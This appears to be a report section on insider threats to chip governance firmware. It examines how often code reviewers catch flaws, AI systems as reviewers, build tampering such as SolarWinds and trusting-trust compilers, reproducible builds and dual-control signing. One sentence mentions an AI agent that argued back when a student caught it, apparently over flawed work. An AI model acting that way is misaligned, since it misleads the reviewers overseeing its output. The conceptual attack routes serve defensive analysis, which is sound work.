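| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function with known dangers | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
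| Poor synchronisation of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation, for example of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Insufficient checking that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers were good at finding problems that were visible in a few lines of code, but bad at finding those that required running the program or understanding how distant parts of it fitted together.

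Chromium OS reviewers missed most of the defects in input validation, access control and authenticity checks. This is discouraging for governance firmware, because a chip with a licence limit relies on these functions to check whether a licence is genuine, whether it has expired and whether a command to change the limit comes from someone entitled to give it. The result comes from one project, and 13 authenticity defects are a small sample, but a chipmaker would be unwise to assume that its reviewers are much better at finding such defects.

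Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of what distinguished the successful reviews. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched many directories, and more likely to catch one when they had often reviewed the same file before or when the review took longer. If the change's author had labelled it a bug fix, the odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high, perhaps because reviewers were already expecting defects.

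People who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch a security defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may become tired or hurried, or that finding security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing does not develop. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, but a team could respond to all of them by giving governance code to a few reviewers who know those files well and limiting their other reviews.

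### Knowing who wrote the code

More recent experiments have mostly examined how reviewers respond to AI-written code. They also show that information about who wrote the code can affect how reviewers judge it.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that the code author's stated job title biased reviewers' ratings, but disclosure of whether the author had used AI did not. Each participant rated four pieces of code, three of which contained inserted bugs. The review page gave the author's title as either "Level 1" (a junior engineer) or "Principal", and showed whether the author had used AI. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so the results could not be due to real differences in quality between junior and senior engineers' code.

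Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found that being told an AI model had written a fix swayed some people. They asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, they told the participants that a human had written one fix and an AI model the other, though AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but there was a tendency to switch to the supposedly human fix, and some participants admitted this bias.

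Labelling code as AI-generated can also make reviewers look at it for longer without making them more thorough. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed human-written Python code. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex passages when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. The code contained inserted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the participants found, so the extra time may or may not have helped.

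An insider submits code under a name that reviewers know, usually with a job title and a history of good work. The first two experiments suggest that such information can affect how people judge identical code, but none of these experiments measured how often a trusted colleague could get malicious code approved. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites earlier research with eye tracking and medical imaging that also found that reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code. A company could hide authors' names during review, though in a small firmware team people would often guess who wrote the code.

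### An insider chooses the flaw

This evidence mostly concerns accidental flaws, or researchers' imitations of them, which is its main limit. Experimenters want a fair test, so Braz and colleagues made sure in their first experiment that the visible code was enough to detect either flaw, and before the second they confirmed that two security engineers could find both. An insider can instead choose a flaw that colleagues are unlikely to notice, and also chooses when to submit it and often who will review it.

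Familiarity between colleagues may both help and harm code review. In Chromium OS, authors and reviewers who had often reviewed each other's work caught more defects, and Paul and colleagues think this is because they had learned each other's weaknesses. A dishonest author learns the reviewer's weaknesses in the same way. The author can also answer objections, whereas in an experiment nobody defends the code. Even the student who caught the AI agent in July 2026 began to doubt himself when it argued back.

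An insider's choice of flaws is limited because a planted flaw has to be useful to the attacker, and a reviewer who asks why a change is necessary may notice that the explanation is weak. A chipmaker's reviewers also know their code much better than volunteers in an online experiment do. Even so, the measured detection rates are probably too high to apply directly to insiders.

Direct tests with deceptive code are rarer. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers reported that they had sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel's maintainers to test their review process. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write warhead-verification software that looked honest but could produce a false result.

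*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of software-security practitioners from industry, concludes that there is no reliable automated way to detect malicious changes, so human review is the usual fallback. Part of the difficulty is theoretical, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever behave in a given way. Some participants suggested sandboxing, which confines code to limit the damage it can do. This would help with a driver or a library, but less with the code that checks whether a licence is valid, because a flaw there would do its damage through decisions the code has to be allowed to make.

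### How much another reviewer adds

An obvious response is to require more reviewers. If each of *n* reviewers has a probability *p* of detecting a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the study, 21% of participants found the unchecked number. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, one reviewer will miss it 80% of the time, two will both miss it 64% of the time and three will all miss it 51% of the time. Ten reviewers would still all miss it 11% of the time, and a company would need 14 to get the figure below 5%.

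Improving each reviewer is usually a better use of money than adding more. Reviewers instructed to look for security problems had a 54% detection rate, compared with 12% for uninstructed reviewers. At those rates, one instructed reviewer would do about as well as six uninstructed ones, and three independent instructed reviewers would all miss a flaw about 10% of the time.

Even these figures are too favourable, because reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Colleagues often have similar training, use the same tools and share ideas about what a review is for, so a flaw that one of them overlooks is more likely than average to escape the next. In an extreme case, every reviewer would notice the same 20% of flaws and nobody would notice the other 80%. The average detection rate would still be 0.2, but a team of three or even thirty would miss 80% of flaws. Real teams fall somewhere between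 this case and full independence. An insider who knows the team will try to pick a flaw that nobody on it would notice, for which *p* may be close to zero. If *p* is 0.02, three independent reviewers miss the flaw 94% of the time.

Deference makes the problem worse. In many review systems, the second reviewer can see that the first has approved. Suppose each later reviewer relies on earlier approval half the time and reads the code properly the other half. With *p* = 0.2, such a reviewer misses the flaw 90% of the time on average, so the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, instead of 51%. If every reviewer sees the author's job title and it biases them in the same direction, their errors will also tend to coincide.

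In data from Chromium OS, Paul and colleagues found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a review caught a security defect. Extra reviewers may still help, since a project may assign more of them to changes that are harder to understand, which would hide the benefit. But the finding gives a chipmaker little reason to believe that a third approver will help as much as the formula predicts. Asking reviewers to record their conclusions before they see anyone else's would at least reduce deference.

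Repeated runs of a randomised test come closer to the independence the formula requires. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool based on fuzzing, the method OSS-Fuzz uses to test programs with unusual inputs. The researchers ran Lily 20 times on each of 63 changes and releases containing real or synthetic backdoors. It detected every backdoor in at least one run, and succeeded in 90% of the 260 runs on individual changes and 83% of the 1,000 runs on releases.

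The program with the worst results had a detection rate of 39% on releases. If that rate held for each of its releases, ten independent runs would all miss the backdoor less than 1% of the time. The false-alarm rate was low. These results weaken the industry summit's conclusion that no reliable automated method exists, at least for the kinds of backdoors in the experiment.

However, Lily depends on harnesses, the small programs that feed inputs to the code under test. Some of its weaker results were due to older, less developed harnesses. Firmware that needs special hardware to run can be hard to test this way, and someone at the chipmaker has to write the harness and decide what it covers.

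### Three threats that SLSA leaves open

At its highest source level, SLSA requires two people to agree to every change, and an approval lapses if the author modifies the change afterwards. SLSA also lists three threats that make a review ineffective even when everyone appears to have followed the procedure, but version 1.2 states that it does not currently address them.

Two trusted people can collude, with one writing a bad change and the other approving it. SLSA notes that a company can make this harder by requiring additional or more senior reviewers, with diminishing returns. If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of catching the change, the chance that all of them miss it is 51%. If one of the three is working with the author, only two can raise an objection, and the chance of a miss rises to 64%.

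Another is a change that looks benign but is malicious, which SLSA also calls a "bugdoor". The standard covers changes that a reviewer cannot see properly. For instance, the review system should display an altered image instead of its raw data. But SLSA has no remedy for a reviewer who sees every line and still reaches the wrong conclusion. The experiments with inserted flaws come closest to measuring this threat, and they suggest it is serious even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer.

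The remaining threat is approval without reading, or "rubber stamping". The system records that an authorised person clicked a button, and the record is the same whether that person spent an hour on the code or none. Measuring how long the page was open would help little, because people in the eye-tracking experiment looked longer without reading more thoroughly. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless known error, as Braz and colleagues did in their first experiment, and checking whether reviewers report it before the change is accepted.

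### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change, including the long and tedious ones, and a company can tell it each time to look for security problems. Such systems have been finding serious flaws in widely used software since at least 2024. That November, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database program built into many other programs. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. The case shows that AI-assisted audits can find important flaws that earlier checks missed, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits overlooked.

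Controlled tests suggest that detection depends heavily on the type of flaw. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) reports small experiments on Python functions with one inserted bug each. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all five in every run. When recognising the bug required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates, but in all five runs the AI reviewer questioned an assumption about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct.

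The researchers then gave five such functions to four models from three families, five times each, and again found detection rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model family. Five functions are too few to establish a general detection rate, and later models may do better. But the results do show why running the same reviewer repeatedly may add little. If a model has no chance of recognising a flaw, then by the formula a hundred runs are no more likely to find it than one.

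The work's title suggests a remedy, which is to check code against a written specification of what it should do. This would suit governance firmware, whose rules are often easy to state. A specification might require the chip to reject an expired licence in every operating mode. Someone other than the programmer should write the specification, so that a dishonest programmer cannot leave out the case that matters.

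A reviewer may also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that correctly blocked a change but missed the actual vulnerability, which broke the separation between projects' access rights. If the author then fixes only what the reviewer flagged, the vulnerability remains. The paper also notes that the evidence may be in unchanged code elsewhere in the project, so an AI reviewer that sees only the changed lines may be unable to find it.

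False alarms matter as much as detection when planted flaws are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 10,000 contains a planted flaw, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of malicious changes and 1% of honest ones. Over 10,000 changes, engineers would have to investigate about 100 false alarms for a 90% chance of finding the one malicious change. A company should therefore measure an AI reviewer on ordinary honest changes as well as on code with known flaws.

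Engineers who receive too many poor warnings may start ignoring the good ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers on GitHub changed their code in response to 60% of valid comments from humans, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. They responded better to short comments about specific lines. Developers may heed current tools more often than the ones studied. A company could require a named engineer to answer every security warning before the change can go ahead.

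AI also increases the amount of code that people have to review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that AI agents' security changes took longer to get through review than their other changes. For Claude Code, the median was 5.13 hours for security changes and 1.71 hours for others, and the extra time involved more discussion and correction. Reviewers often handled configuration changes faster, which is a concern for firmware if a setting can turn off a protection.

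Even helpful AI output takes up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments at Meta in which reviewers who saw AI-written fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking those too. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens and showed them in full only to the code's authors.

A chipmaker whose engineers produce several times as much code with AI will have to spend more time on review or accept quicker reviews. If quicker reviews cut each reviewer's chance of catching a flaw from 20% to 10%, the chance that three independent reviewers all missed it would rise from 51% to 73%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers about AI-written changes, identifies the central research problem as knowing when such changes come with independent, verifiable assurance and when they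 merely pass uncertainty on to the human reviewer.

A review's independence is especially doubtful when the same model wrote the code, because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. A model from another family may have different gaps, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports differences between families that make this worth trying. But counting two AI approvals as two independent reviews would be risky without first measuring how often both models miss the same flaws.

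This kind of overlap can also arise in research on AI reviewers. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how AI reviewers handle plausible but wrong fixes. They disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the manuscript. For one of the research questions, it helped classify the reviews and settled disagreements with a second Claude model, and no person checked those classifications. The human authors divided the 90 test fixes among themselves to check the labels, and they reviewed the analysis and the text. Few companies are likely to document as carefully which model checked which work.

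People can depend less on an AI reviewer's judgement if it produces tests they can run themselves. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) describes trying this on an open-source Nvidia design for an AI accelerator. The code was hardware design code, not firmware, and nobody had planted a flaw in it. The AI workflow found that the module receiving configuration requests did not check whether the sender had permission, and it generated tests to confirm this. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests and passed 30 of them on to other parts of the accelerator. The other request used an address that belonged to none of those parts.

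Hasan and colleagues do not claim that every chip with this design is vulnerable, because another component may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. Checking for this requires examining the complete chip. But an engineer who distrusts the AI's reasoning can rerun the simulation and see what the module does.

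## Changing the program during the build

Reviewers, whether human or AI, read source code, but the chip runs the file that the build produces. The source is only one of the inputs that determine what this file contains. In symbols,

*m* = *B*(*s*, *d*, *t*, *p*).

Here *m* is the finished firmware file and *s* is the source code that the engineers reviewed. The dependencies *d* are libraries and other code from outside the project. The tools *t* include the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. The parameters *p* are the settings and scripts that determine which files are included and which options are turned on. *B* is the machine that runs the build. Anyone who controls *d*, *t*, *p* or *B* can change *m* without changing *s*.

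The change can be as small as switching on a debugging option. Firmware often has options that skip a check so that engineers can test unfinished boards, and reviewers could reasonably approve one that skips a licence check. If somebody then built the release with that option on, the chip would not enforce its licence, even though every line of the source had been reviewed.

Dependencies can change in the same way. SLSA gives the example of event-stream, in which an attacker controlled an innocuous component that other programs used. The attacker published a malicious version without a matching change to its source code, so reading the source would have given no warning.

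### The SolarWinds attack

In 2020, attackers used a build machine to put a backdoor into Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. US government agencies used Orion widely, and the government later identified the attackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The attackers had been inside SolarWinds for a long time. The company at first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. Four months later, SolarWinds gave an earlier date in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which described evidence that the attackers had compromised credentials and studied the company's development and email systems for at least nine months before October 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the start as early as January 2019 in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

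In October 2019 the attackers added test code to Orion to see whether they could get it through the build. They began inserting the real backdoor in February 2020. *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated the attack, describes a hidden program on a build server. When the server began to compile Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. The attackers also took care not to break the build, because developers would have investigated a failure. The company's source repository never changed, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor.

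SolarWinds then signed the altered software through its normal process. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one backdoored component to 24 March 2020. *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, from the security training organisation SANS, says that the certificate was valid and that SANS analysts did not believe anyone had compromised it.

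The company released three affected versions between March and June. Nearly 18,000 customers received one, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. Some customers never installed the update, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the attackers pursued only a small share of the rest.

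The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the attack. Its chief executive described the investigation to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye followed up and learned that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff worked on the case, and the company announced the break-in on 8 December, when it still did not know how the attackers had got in.

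After exhausting almost every other lead, FireEye examined one of its SolarWinds servers. It decided to decompile the entire SolarWinds platform (convert the machine code back into a more readable form) and found the backdoor. It told SolarWinds on 12 December, more than eight months after the signature FireEye had dated to March.

A chipmaker should not count on a customer to find planted code the way FireEye did. FireEye had unusual skills and a strong reason to look, because somebody had broken into its network. A planted flaw that made a chip accept an expired licence would not harm a customer's network or set off an alert about a strange phone.

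SolarWinds changed its certificates and re-signed all its products, but did not regard this as enough. Its new chief executive told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate" and that the company would build its software in several independent systems.

### What an employed build engineer could do

The SolarWinds attackers were outsiders, and they spent most of their effort acquiring the access and knowledge that a build engineer has from the start. They needed credentials and months of observation. CrowdStrike notes that they understood Orion's build chain before they developed the program that tampered with it. They then had to keep that program running on the build server undetected.

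A build engineer knows the system and has permission to change it. Editing scripts, updating compilers and choosing library versions are part of the job, so an insider could make a malicious change openly and describe it as maintenance. If the change caused a strange error, the company might well ask the same engineer to investigate.

An employee has more to lose than a foreign intelligence officer, so logs and approval rules that the employee cannot alter may have some deterrent effect.

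Even an honest build engineer can produce a malicious file if the compiler is corrupt. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognised the source code of Unix's login program and added a secret password to the result. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second trick. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both tricks whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every later copy of the compiler would still contain them, "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He also warned that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels of a system, and firmware is one of the lowest.

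### Isolated builds and provenance

The simplest defence is to limit what can affect the build. In an isolated build, the company creates a fresh environment for each release from a fixed image. The image is a stored copy of an operating system and its tools. The build can use only the inputs on an approved list and cannot fetch others from the network. The system compares the hash of each input with the hash on the list and stops the build if they differ. When the build ends, the system deletes the environment.

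Starting each build in a fresh environment would have removed the SolarWinds attackers' program, which stayed on the build server and restarted whenever the server did. The attackers would have had to tamper with the image or with the platform that creates the environments. Fewer people can normally reach those, but the engineer who prepares the image is one of them. Isolation also doesn't protect against a malicious input that has been approved, because its hash will be on the approved list.

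Provenance adds a record that other people can check. The build platform notes the source revision, the parameters and other inputs, runs the build, computes the hash of the output and signs a statement containing all of this. Before accepting the file, a verifier makes three comparisons:

- the hash in the statement with the hash of the actual file;
- the source revision in the statement with the revision that the company approved;
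- the build platform and parameters in the statement with the ones that the company expects.

SLSA defines three levels for builds, which differ mainly in how hard it is to falsify this record.

| Build level | Main requirement | What an insider would need to do to falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Edit it, since the level does not require a signature |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Attack the platform or interfere with the build |
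| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Exploit a weakness in the platform or misuse an administrator's control of it |

Level 1 helps catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong revision. Level 2 is meant partly to deter people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, an engineer who can change only the build script cannot use it to obtain the signing key and forge provenance. The script can still alter the firmware, but if the script is stored with the source, the provenance identifies the revision that contains the changed script.

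The standard's principle is to trust a few platforms and verify everything they produce. A security engineer examines a platform thoroughly once, and after that a computer can check each file's provenance. This is efficient, but it concentrates trust in the people who run the platform.

The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the official build server while it was compiling the official source. If that server had also produced provenance, the statement could have listed the correct revision, the correct server, and the hash of the backdoored file, and all three comparisons would have succeeded. SLSA's higher levels would have made the server harder to subvert, but a verifier who reads provenance does not repeat the build, and so has to trust the platform's record of it.

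### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, other people can repeat the work. Two parties take the same source, dependencies, tools and parameters and build the firmware on separate machines, *B*₁ and *B*₂:

*m*₁ = *B*₁(*s*, *d*, *t*, *p*) and *m*₂ = *B*₂(*s*, *d*, *t*, *p*).

The parties then compare *H*(*m*₁) with *H*(*m*₂). If the build is reproducible and nobody has interfered, the hashes match. If somebody has tampered with one machine, the hashes differ, and engineers can compare the two files to find where. The parties don't need to trust each other, because one honest party with a clean machine is enough to expose the tampering, as long as somebody acts on the mismatch.

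This test would very probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because a clean machine building from the unmodified repository would have produced a file without it. SolarWinds says that since the attack it has begun building its software in three separate environments, with separate user credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three. An administrator with access to all three could still do so, so the separate credentials matter as much as the number of machines.

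Builds that no one has tampered with can still differ. Compilers and packaging tools often put the current date or a folder name into the file, or they process files in whatever order the machine lists them. Developers have to remove these sources of variation or hold them constant before the comparison is useful.

Open-source software has made considerable progress toward reproducible builds. In 2025, researchers at Télécom Paris reported rebuilding 709,816 packages from Nix, a large open-source software collection, using snapshots from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% could be built again. Between 69% and 91% of the packages in a snapshot matched the originals bit for bit, and the proportion tended to rise over time. Build dates inside the files accounted for about 15% of the mismatches.

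Those figures are impressive for a collection of that size, but they also show why a mismatch alone does not prove tampering. In the best snapshot, roughly one package in eleven still failed to match, and nearly all of those differences presumably had innocent causes. A chipmaker has far fewer programs, and if it gets its own firmware to match every time, it can stop the release over any mismatch. Engineers who are used to seeing a few unexplained differences could mistake an insider's change for another harmless one.

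For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions and found that most of the effort to keep out malicious code had gone into reproducible builds. Only Wolfi actively scanned its packages for malware, and three of the researchers worked for the company that maintains it. They also tested six open-source malware scanners. Most raised many false alarms and seldom detected real malware, while those with fewer false alarms tended to miss too much. At least with these tools, scanning the finished file is therefore a poor substitute for checking how it was built.

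The comparison cannot reveal tampering in the inputs that both parties start from, so rebuilding from the compromised xz archives would not have exposed the backdoor. Lins and colleagues recommend making the creation of source archives reproducible too. They identify Autoconf, a tool that xz used to adapt the build to each machine, as an obstacle. This adaptation can produce a different file on every machine, even when no one has tampered with the build.

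### Checking one compiler against another

If everyone who rebuilds the firmware uses the same corrupt compiler, they all get the same corrupt file and the hashes match. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for this problem. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check whether the first one corresponds to its own source code.

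Suppose a company has a compiler *A*, as a file it can run, and the source code *s*ₐ from which *A* supposedly came. In the simplest case, *A*'s developers produced it by having an earlier copy of *A* compile this same source. The company also has an unrelated compiler *T* that can translate *s*ₐ. The test has three steps:

1. Compile *s*ₐ with *T*, which gives a new compiler *A*₁.
2. Compile *s*ₐ again, this time with *A*₁, which gives *A*₂.
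3. Compare *A*₂ with the original *A*, bit for bit.

*A*₁ will normally differ considerably from *A*, because *T* generates machine code in its own way. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same when they run, and should produce the same output when they compile *s*ₐ. If *A* has not been subverted, it produces an exact copy of itself, so *A*₂ should be identical to *A*.

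If *A* contains Thompson's hidden tricks, the final comparison fails. The tricks are not in *s*ₐ, and *T* presumably does not add them, so they do not get into *A*₁ or *A*₂. Wheeler's 2009 version of the test added the case where a different compiler originally produced *A*. In that case, the company uses the source code of that parent compiler in the first step.

*T* only has to be free of anything that would affect this particular test. The defender can choose it long after the attacker has corrupted *A*, so the attacker would have to guess the choice or corrupt every plausible candidate. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately malicious.

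Some practical difficulties are the same as for other reproducible builds. The compiler that produces the final copy must always give the same output for the same input. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. In Wheeler's tests with a small C compiler, one mismatch came from an ordinary bug in how the compiler handled 8-bit numbers. Someone has to investigate each mismatch before calling it an attack.

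A compiler that passes the test may still have malicious source code. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which by default added calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. Wheeler's test would typically not detect such a feature. If the feature is in the compiler's source code, the executable matches its source and the test succeeds. People can then look for unwanted behaviour by reading the source, which is much easier than reading machine code.

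### Why chip firmware is harder to check

The figures for Nix come from open-source software, which anyone can rebuild, but chip firmware is usually closed. Nvidia, for example, has published source code for part of its Linux driver since 2022 but distributes the firmware for the control processor on its chips as a signed binary, which outsiders cannot rebuild.

A company that keeps its source code secret can still rebuild its own firmware. SolarWinds also sells closed-source software, and its three build environments can still expose a rogue build engineer to the rest of the company. Outsiders, however, learn only what the company chooses to tell them, a problem that SLSA acknowledges. A verifier can trace a file in an open-source package to a public repository, but has to trust the vendor's statements about a closed product. The standard suggests that customers could require compliance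 by contract or certification by an outside auditor. An auditor could also repeat the build on a separate machine at the chipmaker's premises without taking the source away.

An auditor may find that even the chipmaker lacks some of the source code. Firmware often includes code licensed from other companies, and some suppliers deliver it only as machine code. The chipmaker can confirm that every build uses the same supplied file, but it cannot check how the supplier made that file. Wheeler describes a similar problem with hardware. Companies that license circuit designs typically forbid chip designers and manufacturers to obtain or use information about what the designs contain, so increasingly nobody at the chipmaker is legally allowed to know everything that is supposed to be on the chip. For the parts of the firmware that enforce a licence limit or a location check, a chipmaker could negotiate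 better terms or write the code itself.

Proprietary tools cause related problems. A processor inside an AI chip may need a special compiler from a single supplier. Diverse double-compiling can handle an unusual processor, because *T* can generate code for a different kind of machine, but it requires the special compiler's source code, and the company may have bought only the executable. Licences can also limit how many machines may run a tool, or forbid outside auditors from using it. If a supplier withdraws an old version, it may become impossible to repeat a build from five years ago exactly.

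Signatures inside the firmware also interfere with the comparison. An independent verifier does not have the chipmaker's private key, so it cannot reproduce the chipmaker's signature. If the signature sits in a separate block at the end of the file, the verifier can leave it out and compare everything else. But firmware packages often contain several signed components inside a larger signed file. Common signature methods also use a random value, so even the chipmaker gets a different signature each time it signs the same component.

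The company can avoid much of this by comparing the builds before anyone signs them, and it could refuse to sign unless they match. It still has to check that the signed package contains those builds and nothing else. An outsider who receives only the final package may have to rely on the company's own tool to separate the signatures from the code. Some manufacturers also encrypt their firmware, which an outsider cannot compare without the decryption key.

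A company that overcame all these obstacles would know that its firmware matches its source, but the firmware would still contain any flaw that somebody planted in that source. Suppose an engineer writes a licence check that accepts one invalid expiry date as if it were years away, and a reviewer misses it. Three honest teams with clean machines and sound compilers would build identical files, and the provenance would correctly name the approved revision, but every chip that installed the update would accept the invalid date.

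## What two people at the signing step can check

The update with the faulty licence check would reach the signing step with a clean record, and under dual control two people would have to approve it. Whether they can catch the flaw depends on what they see and how much of it they can check themselves.

### A signing session

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), guidance written by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency, divides code signing among three roles. The developer writes and builds the code and submits it for signing. The signer manages the private key and makes sure that only authorised code gets a signature. The verifier, which for chip firmware is the start-up check, determines whether the signature is valid. With firmware, one company typically controls all three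 roles.

Cooper and colleagues recommend further divisions inside the company. It should keep a list of who may submit code for each project and check the list regularly. Whoever administers the signing system should not also submit code to it. A separate system should sign test versions, using keys that chips in the field do not accept. Cooper and colleagues recommend dual control only mildly, telling companies to "consider requiring two people to approve code for signing", to use multi-factor authentication, or to do both.

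In a company that follows this advice, a session for the location-check update might go like this:

1. The release maintainer submits a request containing the hash of the finished file, the version number, the intended chip and links to the review, build and test records.
2. The signing system confirms the maintainer's identity and checks that the maintainer may submit firmware for this product.
3. Two authorised signers log in separately, each with a personal smart card and PIN. Each compares the hash and version number on the screen with those in the release documents, then approves or refuses.
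4. The hardware security module confirms that the approvals came from two different people and computes the signature with the production key.
5. The signing system writes the time, the key, the hash and both signers' names to a log that neither of them can alter.
6. The release system attaches the signature to the file, and a test engineer confirms that a sample chip accepts it.

Some companies hold the session in a locked room and others let the signers approve from their desks. The amount of information also varies. At a minimum the signers see the hash and nothing else. A more generous screen might show them the following:

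| What the signers see | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Product, version number and intended chip | The release maintainer's request |
| Hash of the file | The release system |
| Confirmation that reviewers approved the changes | The version-control system |
| Source revision and build number | The build system |
| Test result | The test engineers' report |
| Name of the signing key | The signing system |

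A signer can easily verify some of this, for example by downloading the file, computing its hash on another computer and reading the version number in its header. The signer can also ask whether the company had planned a release that week. But the rows about review, building and testing contain other people's conclusions, and both signers read the same rows.

### What a second signer prevents

The clearest benefit is that no employee can sign an unauthorised file alone. A bribed signer, or a thief with one signer's stolen card and PIN, still needs a second person's approval. It is also harder to use the key secretly, because at least one other person knows about the session and the log contains two names. Cooper and colleagues advise companies to review that log regularly for unusual use of the keys.

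A second signer can also catch honest mistakes. The maintainer may have submitted last month's file or a version for a different chip, or requested the production key for a test build. These errors are visible in the few lines the signers can read, and someone who did not prepare the request has a fair chance of noticing them.

Requiring a second signer can make key misuse much less likely. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance in a given year of approving an unauthorised file because of greed, pressure or a stolen card. If one signer is enough, the chance of misuse is 1%. If the module requires both, and the two risks are independent, the chance of misuse is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower.

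Assuming that the two signers are independent is optimistic, because both may report to the same manager, who wants the file signed, or use workstations with the same malware. If there is a 1% chance of a problem with one signer, and that problem raises the chance of a problem with the other to 10%, the chance of a problem with both is 0.1%.

Most companies also need spare signers, so that a holiday does not delay an urgent fix. If any two of five authorised people can sign, there are ten possible pairs. The chance that at least two of the five would approve an unauthorised file is then about 0.1%, again assuming independence, compared with 4.9% if any one of them could sign alone.

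These figures all depend on the module enforcing the rule. An administrator who can create a second account, or reduce the required number of approvals to one, can get around it. The recommendation to separate the administrator from the people who submit code therefore matters as much as the number of signers.

### Why a second signer rarely catches a planted flaw

The calculation for a planted flaw is different because nobody at the signing step has to be dishonest. Let *r* be the probability that code review catches a particular flaw. Let *b* be the probability that the build checks catch it if review does not, and *s* the probability that the signers catch it if it gets that far. The company then signs the flaw with probability

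(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*).

The formula needs realistic values, but the checks do not have to be independent, because each value applies only to flaws that got past the earlier checks.

For illustration, let *r* = 0.3, a value between the detection rates that experimenters measured with and without an instruction to look for security problems. If the flaw is in the approved source, an untampered build reproduces it, so *b* = 0. If the signers see only a hash, *s* = 0. The company then signs the flaw with probability 0.7 × 1 × 1, or 70%.

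Adding signers changes nothing, because people who have no chance of noticing the flaw will all miss it, however many there are.

| Arrangement | Chance that the company signs the flaw |
|---|---|
| One signer who sees only the hash | 70% |
| Five signers who see only the hash | 70% |
| Two signers who each catch 1% of the flaws that reach them | 69% |
| One signer who sees only the hash, after better review (*r* = 0.5) | 50% |
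| Two signers who also read the source changes and each catch 20% | 45% |

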